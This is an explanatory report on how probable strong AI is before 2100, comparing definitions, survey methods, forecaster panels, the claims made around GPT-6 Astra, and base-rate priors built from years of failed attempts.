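# The probability of strong AI before 2100, and why ordinary people find such forecasts hard to take seriously

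## What does it mean to give strong AI a probability before 2100?

Strong AI is a machine that matches or surpasses people at practically all mental work, from diagnosing illness to proving theorems. Computer scientists have pursued something like it since the 1950s, and people have tried to predict its arrival for nearly as long. Today's forecasts come from surveys of AI researchers, websites that pool many forecasters' estimates, and models that extrapolate growth in computing power. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that forecasts from all three sources have moved towards earlier dates over the past five years. They also find that much of the apparent disagreement between forecasters arises because they define strong AI differently.

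The philosopher John Searle introduced the phrase "strong AI" in 1980, in "Minds, Brains, and Programs", for the claim that a computer running the right program would really have a mind and understand what it reads. He thought the claim was false. Even if a machine outperformed every lawyer and chemist, that would not settle whether it had a mind. The forecasts are about performance, so this report does not use the phrase in Searle's sense.

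### Rival tests

The research group AI Impacts runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers. It asks them about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI): unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The two are nearly the same in principle, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Yet Sarma and colleagues report that in the 2023 survey the median date, the year by which a forecaster gives the event a 50% chance, was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. In some places they treat the gap as a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content. This fits better than the explanation they give elsewhere, that full automation needs economic deployment as well as capability. That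 explanation can't be quite right, because the survey question is about what machines could do, whether or not any firm adopts them.

HLMI has no single definition. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the term for a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That is a far easier test than doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

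Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most common name for strong AI and the most loosely defined. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined it in its charter by performance on most economically valuable work. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation that builds puzzle tests for AI, counts a system as AGI if it can learn any skill that a person can, and as efficiently. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues took a model of human cognition from psychometrics, split it into ten domains such as reasoning and memory, and graded AI systems on each. On their scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 27% of AGI and GPT-5 57%.

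Transformative AI is any AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. This is a different kind of test because it depends on the AI's effects on the world rather than on the machine itself.

A hypothetical system illustrates how much these tests differ. It runs in a data centre and matches the best professionals at anything a person can do at a desk. It has no body, and an hour of its work costs $500.

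- It is strong AI, since it covers practically all mental work.
- It fails HLMI twice over. It can't unblock a drain, and it costs more than the bookkeeper it would replace. It fails full automation of labour for the same reasons.
- Whether it passes OpenAI's test depends on how much of the economy is desk work, and on whether work at $500 an hour counts.
- If it needs ten thousand practice rounds to learn a card game that a child learns in an afternoon, it fails ARC Prize's test.
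- Whether it is transformative depends on its owners. A million copies working on drug design and battery chemistry might remake the economy. One copy under lock and key in a government building would change very little.

The reverse mismatch is also possible. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* concentrates on systems that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Such a system could transform the world and still be very bad at teaching seven-year-olds.

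Forecasts can also refer to different moments. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it is widely deployed, and when productivity or employment measurably shifts. American factories took two to four decades after they first adopted electricity to show sector-wide productivity gains. Software spreads faster, so the lag for AI may be shorter. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

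### A number for something that happens once

A 70% probability of strong AI before 2100 is usually understood as a degree of belief. A forecaster who gives it would regard 70 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if strong AI arrives before 2100 and nothing otherwise. The 50% chance of heads in a coin toss can describe how often heads comes up over many tosses, but the forecast can't describe a frequency in this way because the twenty-first century can't be repeated.

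Treating probabilities as bets also shows when they are inconsistent. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that strong AI arrives before 2100 and a 50% chance that it doesn't. She should then be willing to pay $1.20 for two tickets, one that pays $1 if it arrives and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so she loses 20 cents whatever happens. To avoid sure losses of this kind, the probabilities of an event and its opposite have to add up to 100%. This tests only consistency, so a forecaster who says 3% and 97% passes, as does one who says 70% and 30%.

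Telling good degrees of belief from bad ones takes outcomes, and a lot of them. A standard tool is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. An 80% forecast earns a penalty of 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not. Saying 50% to everything earns 0.25 every time. The rule also rewards honesty. If a forecaster's real degree of belief is $q$ and she announces $p$, the penalty she should expect is

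$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. Exaggerating in either direction costs her, on her own view of the matter.

One can also check a forecaster's calibration over many forecasts, for example whether about 70% of the things she called 70% likely came true. But good calibration doesn't guarantee skill. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A forecaster who can tell wet days from dry ones gets a lower, and therefore better, average Brier score.

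These methods can't do much with a single forecast about 2100. A 70% forecast will score either 0.09 or 0.49, but we may not know which for 74 years, and neither score would show that 70% was the wrong forecast to make in 2026. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and they warn that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about an unprecedented event. Any trust in the forecast has to rest on the forecaster's record on other questions and the arguments behind the forecast.

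### Three statements that sound alike

In 2021, Karnofsky gave transformative AI a bit more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. His median date is therefore about 2060, but the median and the probability by 2100 don't determine each other. Someone with the same median could think transformative AI almost certain by 2100, or think that if it hasn't arrived by 2060 it probably never will.

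A date conditional on arrival is different again. It answers the question "supposing this happens before 2100, when?" To get it, divide by the probability that it happens at all:

$$P(\text{by year } t \mid \text{by } 2100) = \frac{P(\text{by year } t)}{P(\text{by } 2100)}.$$

On Karnofsky's numbers, the conditional median is the year in which his overall probability reaches one third, half of the two thirds he gives for 2100. If his probability rises evenly between 2036 and 2060, that happens around 2050, ten years before his ordinary median, though both medians come from the same beliefs.

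The gap is much wider for a forecaster who doubts that strong AI will arrive this century. Suppose she gives it a 30% chance before 2100, with half of that chance falling before 2050. She has no median date before 2100, but her conditional median is 2050. A headline based on that date, such as "expert expects strong AI by 2050", would misrepresent her view, because she gives strong AI only a 15% chance of arriving by then.

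### Whether AGI already exists

Some people think strong AI already exists, which would leave nothing to forecast. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Its results on ARC-AGI-3 drew more attention. In that test, the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar turn-based games. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize measured Astra at 62.7% with its standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test), which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. With a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long sessions, the score was 99.9%, and Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels.

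OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He did not formally declare it. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived, but did not define it (Expansión, 2026, *La AGI ha llegado*). OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to make that claim (Fortune, 2026).

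ARC Prize, which built the test, disagrees with Huang. It calls Astra a step change but says that it is "not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most real work. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepts that the model looks like a genuine advance but expects it to run into trouble on open-ended tasks, though he calls his view very tentative. A few days later he thought Astra might meet one or two of ten criteria he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

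*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, objects that several of Marcus's ten criteria describe something closer to superintelligence, and that critics keep changing the test. This has some merit, since anyone who picks the test after seeing the results can always say that AI has failed. But Forrester's own bar is low. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that the firm looks for learning, collaboration and tool-building, yet its analysts concede that Astra's learning lasts only for one session, that its collaboration is unreliable, and that it needs close supervision. A human employee with those limits would not be considered competent at practically all mental work.

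The argument continued after OpenAI dropped its planned rollout of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* cites researchers who attribute the record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. ARC Prize's account is milder, saying that its two harnesses differed in what the model could remember.

Huang is right if AGI is defined weakly enough. Fisher and Severini (2025) use "AGI" loosely in *Making AI Inevitable*, to mean AI that can match or surpass human-level intelligence across a range of different tasks. Astra does that, and several earlier models arguably did too, so by this definition the probability of AGI before 2100 is 100%. Strong AI would have to match people at practically all mental work, and nobody has published evidence that Astra or any other system does. But nobody has tested most of that work either, so the lack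 of evidence doesn't show that Astra would fail.

### Four ways to take a forecast seriously

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Congress in 2024 that public and policy conversations often treat AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy (quoted in Fisher and Severini). People who talk that way have heard the forecast but don't believe it. In a weak sense, "taking a forecast seriously" can mean just having heard it. It can also mean agreeing with it when asked, expecting the event within one's own lifetime, or acting on it, and a person can do any of these without the others.

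Suppose a 55-year-old woman hears on the radio that many researchers expect strong AI this century, and she tells a pollster that this sounds likely. She doesn't expect to see it herself, which is consistent with her answer if her median date is 2060, when she would be 89. But if she also takes for granted that her 20-year-old son, who is training as an accountant, will retire from the profession at 67, as his grandfather did, that expectation conflicts with what she told the pollster, because he won't turn 67 until 2073. A pollster who asks only whether strong AI is likely would miss this conflict.

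It is even harder to tell what someone believes from what she does. She may change nothing because she doesn't believe the forecast, or because she believes it and can't think of anything useful to do. People also prepare for events without believing they are likely. A household insures against a fire it does not expect, and defence planners, as Sarma and colleagues observe, prepare for contingencies whose probability they still dispute. Long-term interest rates can be better evidence than one household's plans. If savers expected an enormous rise in incomes within twenty years, they would have less reason to save now, and those rates ought to rise as a result. An economist can look for that rise without asking anyone what they believe.

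## What probabilities do experts and skilled forecasters give?

AI researchers and skilled forecasters mostly put the chance of strong AI, or something close to it, before 2100 at around 80%. But when AI Impacts asked researchers about occupations instead of tasks, their combined answer was close to 50%.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel the question that comes closest to strong AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. The panel also includes superforecasters, who have proven accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions a few months or years ahead.

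Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, across all sectors, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that such a professional does.
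- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This is stricter than strong AI in that the system has to beat someone who is better than nine in ten of the people in the job, but looser in that it can fail at a tenth of the tasks. The price limit is also stricter. It would rule out the $500-an-hour system described earlier, because an hour of human work costs less than $100 in many desk jobs.

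The median expert gave an 80% probability that a majority will agree before 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Supposing that this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047. (Members of the public, who answer many of the same questions, tend to expect less from AI.)

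Multiplying by 80% turns the experts' conditional chances into rough unconditional ones:

$$0.8 \times 0.25 = 20\% \text{ by } 2039, \quad 0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\% \text{ by } 2050, \quad 0.8 \times 0.75 = 60\% \text{ by } 2065.$$

So the experts' unconditional median date is later than 2050. The unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional one reaches 62.5%, which happens in about 2057 if the conditional probability rises in a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures.

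The multiplication would be exact for one person, but it is only approximate for a group's medians, because the panellist with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three panellists give 95%, 80% and 30% for AGI before 2100. Their chances for AGI by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, are 20%, 50% and 90%, in the same order. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panellists' unconditional chances for 2050 are 19%, 40% and 27%, with a median of 27%. If the conditional chances were 50%, 90% and 20% instead, the medians would still multiply to 40%, but the median of the products would be 47.5%. Multiplying medians can therefore give a result that is too high or too low, and measuring the error would require each panellist's answers.

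The panellists also forecast how much AI will matter by 2040 on Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI will rank with agriculture and an 11% chance that it will rank with the rise of humans. The total of 35% is well above the rough 20% for AGI by 2039, although comparing an average with a product of medians is crude. Still, many experts seem to think AI could transform the world before most of the panel would agree that it passes the AGI test.

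### The AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016, AI Impacts has run four surveys asking researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues calculate their headline dates from individual researchers' forecasts. Each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The survey team fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each researcher's three points to get a probability for every year, then averages all the researchers' probabilities year by year. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

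For HLMI, that year was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. In the 2023 survey, after ChatGPT launched, it was 2047. AI Impacts ran a fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian financial news site, reports that the HLMI date in that round was 2042. The wait that researchers expected fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18 years in the 2024 survey.

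The dates forecast for an even chance of full automation of labour have always been much later: 2136, 2164, 2116 and, according to Portfolio, 2098. Only the most recent date falls within this century, and a forecast three years later would not.

According to *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), the average probability of HLMI in the 2023 answers, under the original method, reaches 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110, so it is a little under 80% in 2100. The average probability of full automation in 2100 is a little under 50%.

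The HLMI figure is also conditional on science continuing "without major negative disruption", which AI Impacts told respondents to assume. Anyone who thinks a world war or a terrible pandemic might stop AI research would therefore give a somewhat lower figure.

Grace and colleagues also made an indirect estimate. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it, and projected that rate forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24-year wait for HLMI in the 2023 survey than to the 93-year wait for full automation. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because human-level performance in a single area such as speech recognition or machine translation falls far short of HLMI.

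### How wording changes the answers

In the 2023 survey, 1,714 researchers answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the one about full automation. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views about AI. Yet their forecast dates were 69 years apart, and the gap was still 56 years in the 2024 round.

Grace and colleagues don't know why. They note that only the HLMI question carried the assumption about disruption, but this seems unlikely to account for 69 years. The questions leading up to the full-automation question seem a more likely explanation. Respondents first estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would become automatable. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and estimate a date for that too.

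Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably base their date for "all occupations" on that job, whereas someone who reads "every task" may picture a fairly typical task. If so, the later date, for occupations, is the more careful answer. But picturing a whole job may also bring to mind licences, customers' trust and other obstacles to adoption, which respondents were told to ignore. In that case the later date is too late. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

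Forecasts also depend on whether researchers are asked for a year or a probability. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents how many years it would take until HLMI was 10%, 50% and 90% likely. It asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, and the second group's implied a 50% chance by 2057. The gap appears for individual occupations too. Adamczewski found that the median researcher asked for a probability gave a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043. Among researchers asked for a year, about 85% put the 50% chance in 2043 or sooner.

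If rewording can move a group's median by 17 years, most of its members probably don't have a settled date in mind, which is a good reason to distrust any exact year. The claim that HLMI is more likely than not before 2100 is less affected, since both 2040 and 2057 are well before then. The difference between asking about tasks and asking about occupations is more serious, because in 2023 it moved the date for a 50% chance from one side of 2100 to the other.

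Adamczewski treats the questions about tasks and occupations as two wordings of the same question and pools the answers with equal weight. He also uses the median probability for each year instead of the average. In his analysis of the 2023 answers, the median researcher gives a 20% chance that all tasks or occupations will be automated by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The probability before 2100 is again a little under 80%, but the 50% date is 26 years later than the widely quoted 2047.

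His result depends on choices he doesn't claim to have settled. He is moderately confident that pooling the two questions is an improvement, but has very low confidence that the median is better than the average. Choosing between the median and the average makes a big difference for full automation by 2100, because the answers form large clusters near 0% and 100%. Their average is a little under 50%, which is almost nobody's view. The median isn't much better, since it can jump from one cluster towards the other when a few people change their minds.

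Another option is the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. It combines forecasts of 0.1% and 10% into about 1%, where an ordinary average gives about 5%. Adamczewski couldn't use it because many researchers answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer determines the result.

Pooling the questions also hides how much researchers disagree. In Adamczewski's combined results, the middle half of researchers' probabilities range from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

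People who cite the survey tend to pick the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles citing the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or full automation. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. AI Impacts also led with HLMI when it announced the previous round in *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), though it admitted that leaving out the occupation answers was biased.

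### Earlier dates elsewhere

Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, has much earlier dates. In February 2026 its forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to *Situational Awareness: A Two Year Scorecard* (2026). The scorecard contains at least one error, since it puts the 50% date in the 2023 AI Impacts survey at 2040 instead of 2047. But in late July, Metaculus's own list of questions showed a similar median of October 2032, from about 1,900 forecasters.

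The Metaculus question uses a narrower test than the institute's panel did. To count as the "first general AI system", a machine has to pass a fixed set of challenges, including a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it and the assembly of a model car. A system could pass all of them and still be bad at other work, such as practising law. The difference in tests probably explains some of the gap between 2032 and 2050, and differences in who chooses to forecast AI on a website may also contribute.

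A poll with an even looser test found that many researchers think AGI is already here. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to work on AI. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside its original training, at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Only 3.9% said it could not be achieved. With 103 respondents, chance alone could easily shift each of these percentages by about eight points.

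Forecasts that HLMI will arrive early aren't new. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported on a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave an even chance of HLMI around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The survey used an easier definition of HLMI, and its experts were more confident that HLMI would arrive this century than the institute's panel was in 2026.

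Some well-known forecasters have moved to earlier dates since these surveys. On 5 November 2026 the research group METR reported that AI development at the company Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI, though Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, now expects runaway AI self-improvement in 2027. Most people who worry about such risks still expect the extreme dangers to be a few years away. The institute's panellists answered in May, and they might give earlier dates if asked again today.

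| Source and date of the answers | Who answered | What has to happen | Even chance by | Chance before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Experts | Majority of panel agrees that AI outperforms top-decile professionals at non-physical work, within the cost limit | 2050 if before 2100; roughly 2057 overall | 80% |
| Same | Superforecasters | Same | 2047 if before 2100 | 80% |
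| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 AI researchers | HLMI / full automation | 2061 / 2136 | Over 50% / under 50% |
| Same, 2022 | 738 AI researchers | HLMI / full automation | 2060 / 2164 | Over 50% / under 50% |
| Same, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | HLMI / full automation | 2047 / 2116 | Just under 80% / just under 50% |
| Adamczewski, reanalysis of 2023 | Same researchers | Both questions pooled | 2073 | Just under 80% |
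| Portfolio, December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | HLMI / full automation | 2042 / 2098 | Over 50% / just over 50% |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | About 1,900 website users | Fixed set of challenges | 2032 | Over 50% |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | AI experts | Most professions, at a typical person's level | 2040–2050 | Over 90% |

### Who answers, and who pays

Most researchers AI Impacts contacts don't reply. The response rate was 15% in 2023. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations in the 2024 round and got 2,052 replies (10%), which fell to 1,580 after it removed people it had invited by mistake.

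AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the 2023 survey's 15% response rate as normal for a survey of this size. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. A similar recent survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%. This is a fair answer to the charge that AI Impacts did a bad job, but the results could still be biased if the people who replied differ from those who didn't. Suppose the 15% who replied gave an average probability of 80% for HLMI before 2100, and the other 85% would have given 40%. The average for everyone would then be 46%.

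AI Impacts has some evidence that the researchers who answered its survey don't differ much from those who didn't. Its invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, it offered payment of around $50, and 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 finished the survey. It also looked up the backgrounds of many people who hadn't replied. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and those who did reply expected HLMI earlier, so correcting for this would make the forecast date earlier. Women were about a third less likely to reply than average, but only around a tenth of invitees were women.

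The remaining worry is that people who expect great things from AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. AI Impacts replies that respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, the same as the whole sample. This is some evidence that the extinction results aren't biased in this way, but it doesn't show that those respondents gave the same dates, because a researcher can expect HLMI late and still think it would be dangerous.

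Publishing at a top conference is also an imperfect sign that someone knows where AI is going. The companies building the most advanced systems have been publishing less at these conferences, so their staff are probably underrepresented. These people see unreleased models, which should improve their forecasts, but many of them also have money at stake. Grace and colleagues also note that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. The superforecasters' answers help here because superforecasters earned that title by forecasting accurately. Their 80% isn't fully independent evidence, though, since they presumably read the same papers as the experts, and neither group has a record on questions 74 years ahead. Even near-term questions have been hard for the panel they belong to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future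 of AI Research* reports that AI systems outpaced most panellists' benchmark forecasts.

Critics have also suggested that AI Impacts shapes its survey to please its funders. AI Impacts replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, and that much of it goes to paying respondents to reduce bias. The first point isn't very reassuring, since money may be easy to find because the results suit the funders. A better defence is that AI Impacts publishes the late dates for full automation alongside the early dates for HLMI. Adamczewski's code and the survey data are also public, so a sceptic can rerun the analysis with different choices. Neither would reveal a slanted question, but anyone can read the questions and object to their wording.

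### Asking panellists what the panel will think

A different problem with the institute's panel is that its AGI question is about whether most panellists will agree that AGI exists, and only indirectly about whether it will exist.

This kind of question caused trouble in an earlier survey of the same panel. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each description as the best match at the end of that year. The institute reported the answers as if they were probabilities. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal objected to inferring panellists' own forecasts from what they expect other panellists to say. A panellist who is almost certain that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" should answer 30%, and so should one who thinks 30% is only the most likely result, but neither has given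 a 30% probability of slow progress.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) adds that even the "slow" description was close to AGI, so anyone who expected less progress had no suitable option. A defender of the survey replied that AI in 2025 was already close to having most of the abilities in that description. The institute later agreed to correct its report's description of the results.

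The 2026 AGI question avoids the confusion between percentages and probabilities. It asks for the probability of one event, that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, so 80% is a direct answer. It also doesn't offer a list of scenarios. But the probability that the panel will agree can differ from the probability of AGI itself. Agreement may come several years after the system first exists, so a panellist who expects AGI in 2097 but agreement only in 2105 should give an answer lower than her probability of AGI. A panellist who expects the others to mistake an impressive product for AGI should give a higher one.

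Someone still has to decide whether AGI has arrived, and a panel is a better judge than most because it can replace its members and no single member's odd view of AGI can decide the result. A 2022 forecasting tournament, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, instead asked for the probability that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Bostrom was born in 1973, so the forecast for 2100 depended partly on whether he would live to about 127. Only five AI specialists answered the question, and forecasters made their final updates on 31 October, a month before the launch of ChatGPT.

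## How likely is it before one looks at the technology at all?

Many people who hear that strong AI may arrive this century think the claim is too wild to be likely, even if they can't find a flaw in the arguments for it. Karnofsky, who had the same reaction at first, treats it as an argument about the prior, the probability one assigns before looking at the detailed evidence. He compares it with the doubt most people feel when a founder says her start-up will be the next Google. There may be millions of start-ups, and hardly any become anything like Google, whatever their founders expected. That gives a listener good reason to doubt her before he has read the business plan. She can still persuade him, but she has to show how her company differs from the rest.

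To argue this way about strong AI, a doubter needs an equivalent of "most start-ups fail". Karnofsky considers several, including the decades of AI research that haven't produced it, past waves of AI optimism, the large number of centuries in human history, and two hundred years of steady economic growth.

### Counting the years without success

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) is the most careful attempt to put a number on the prior. It was written for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that Karnofsky then co-led. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that launched AI as a field. Once a year she learns how many researchers and how much computation the field is using, and whether it has built AGI yet, which Davidson defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any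 human, at no greater cost. She never hears about chess programs or ChatGPT. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI by some later date.

Laplace's rule of succession gives one answer. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised it to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It assumes that every year has the same chance of success, and that before the first year any value of that chance is as likely as any other. After $n$ failures, the chance of success in the next year is then $1/(n+2)$. A forecaster would get the same answer by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the $n$ real failures, then calculating the fraction of successes.

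But the rule gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Nobody should have believed that in 1956, because ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

Davidson's remedy is to pretend that there were more failures. With one imaginary success and $b$ imaginary failures, the chance of success in the first year is $1/(1+b)$, and after $n$ real failures it falls to $1/(1+b+n)$. The chance that the next year fails too is $(b+n)/(b+n+1)$, the chance for the year after that is $(b+n+1)/(b+n+2)$, and so on. Multiplying $m$ of these fractions cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator:

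$$P(\text{no success in the next } m \text{ years}) = \frac{b+n}{b+n+m}.$$

The years from 1957 to 2026 count as 70 failures, assuming that GPT-6 Astra doesn't count as AGI and that nothing else arrives before the new year. Another 74 years run from 2027 to 2100. Laplace's rule, with $b=1$, gives a 71/145 (49%) chance that failure continues through all of them, and so a 51% chance of AGI by the end of 2100. Davidson's preferred first-year chance is 1 in 300, which makes $b=299$. The chance of continued failure is then 369/443 (83%), which gives a 17% chance of AGI.

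| Chance of success in 1957 | $b$ | Chance in 2027, after 70 failures | Chance by the end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 | 1 in 72 | 51% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 1 in 170 | 30% |
| 1 in 300 | 299 | 1 in 370 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 1 in 1,070 | 6% |

The 70 years researchers have spent failing to build strong AI are weak evidence that it is far off, although people sometimes treat them as decisive. With $b=299$, the formula gives a 20% chance of success in the first 74 years, and 70 years of failure lower the chance for the next 74 only to 17%. If a project looked likely to take centuries, 70 years without success is about what one should have expected. To justify a figure of 2% or 3% for this century, one would therefore need to have thought AGI extremely hard before anyone tried to build it.

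### Choosing the first-year chance

The result depends mostly on $b$, the number of years within which success had an even chance at the outset. Davidson sets $b$ at 299, which implies that a sensible person in 1956 would have given AGI an even chance of arriving by about 2255.

He arrives at this by comparing AGI with other things, starting with 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields pursued and reached, in a median time of 75 years. Setting $b=75$ would give AGI a 34% chance by 2100, but the list leaves out fields that failed, and AGI may be harder than most of the goals on it. He also looks at inventions that transformed work and society. If there have been two so far, the first-year chance of AGI should be below 1 in 130. Famous unsolved problems in mathematics have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year, although he thinks this comparison is the least informative.

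Davidson calls all these arguments weak. He thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more, and his preferred range for the first-year chance is 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to his report, mistakenly gives his first-year chance as 4%. Using that figure would raise the calculated chance by 2100 from 17% to 44%.

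Other choices matter less:

- Perhaps people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, in which case there have been thousands of failures. But technology advanced very slowly for most of that time. When Davidson weights each year by population, economic growth or technical progress, the years before 1956 amount to between 139 and 220 modern ones. Adding these to the 70 lowers the 17% to between 11% and 13%.
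- AGI might be impossible. Giving this a 10% chance in 1956 lowers the 17% to about 15%.
- One imaginary success is also a choice. Using half a success makes every failure count for more. In Davidson's calculations from 2020, this lowered the chance by 2100 from 33% to 23% for someone who started at 1 in 100.

Such a simple method may seem to give too high a probability to wild ideas, such as the coming of the Messiah or the discovery of the philosopher's stone, which people have also long awaited. Davidson replies that he would use other inputs for these: an earlier start, a higher chance that they are impossible, and a much lower first-year chance, because no serious scientific field is working on them. This is fair, but it means that the person choosing the inputs, rather than the formula, has to separate sensible projects from foolish ones.

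The method also doesn't distinguish between rival definitions of AGI. In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers' forecasts changed by decades when the question was about occupations instead of tasks. Davidson admits that his judgements about $b$ might not change if the definition were slightly easier or harder to meet, so his percentages apply only loosely to AGI.

### Counting researchers or computation instead

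A year in which 50,000 people work on AI probably has a better chance of success than a year in which 50 do. Davidson therefore also counts attempts by adding up the researcher-years of work done so far and treating each 1% increase in the total as one attempt. He uses percentages because he doesn't know even roughly how much work AGI will take. On this view, going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 is as likely to produce AGI as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

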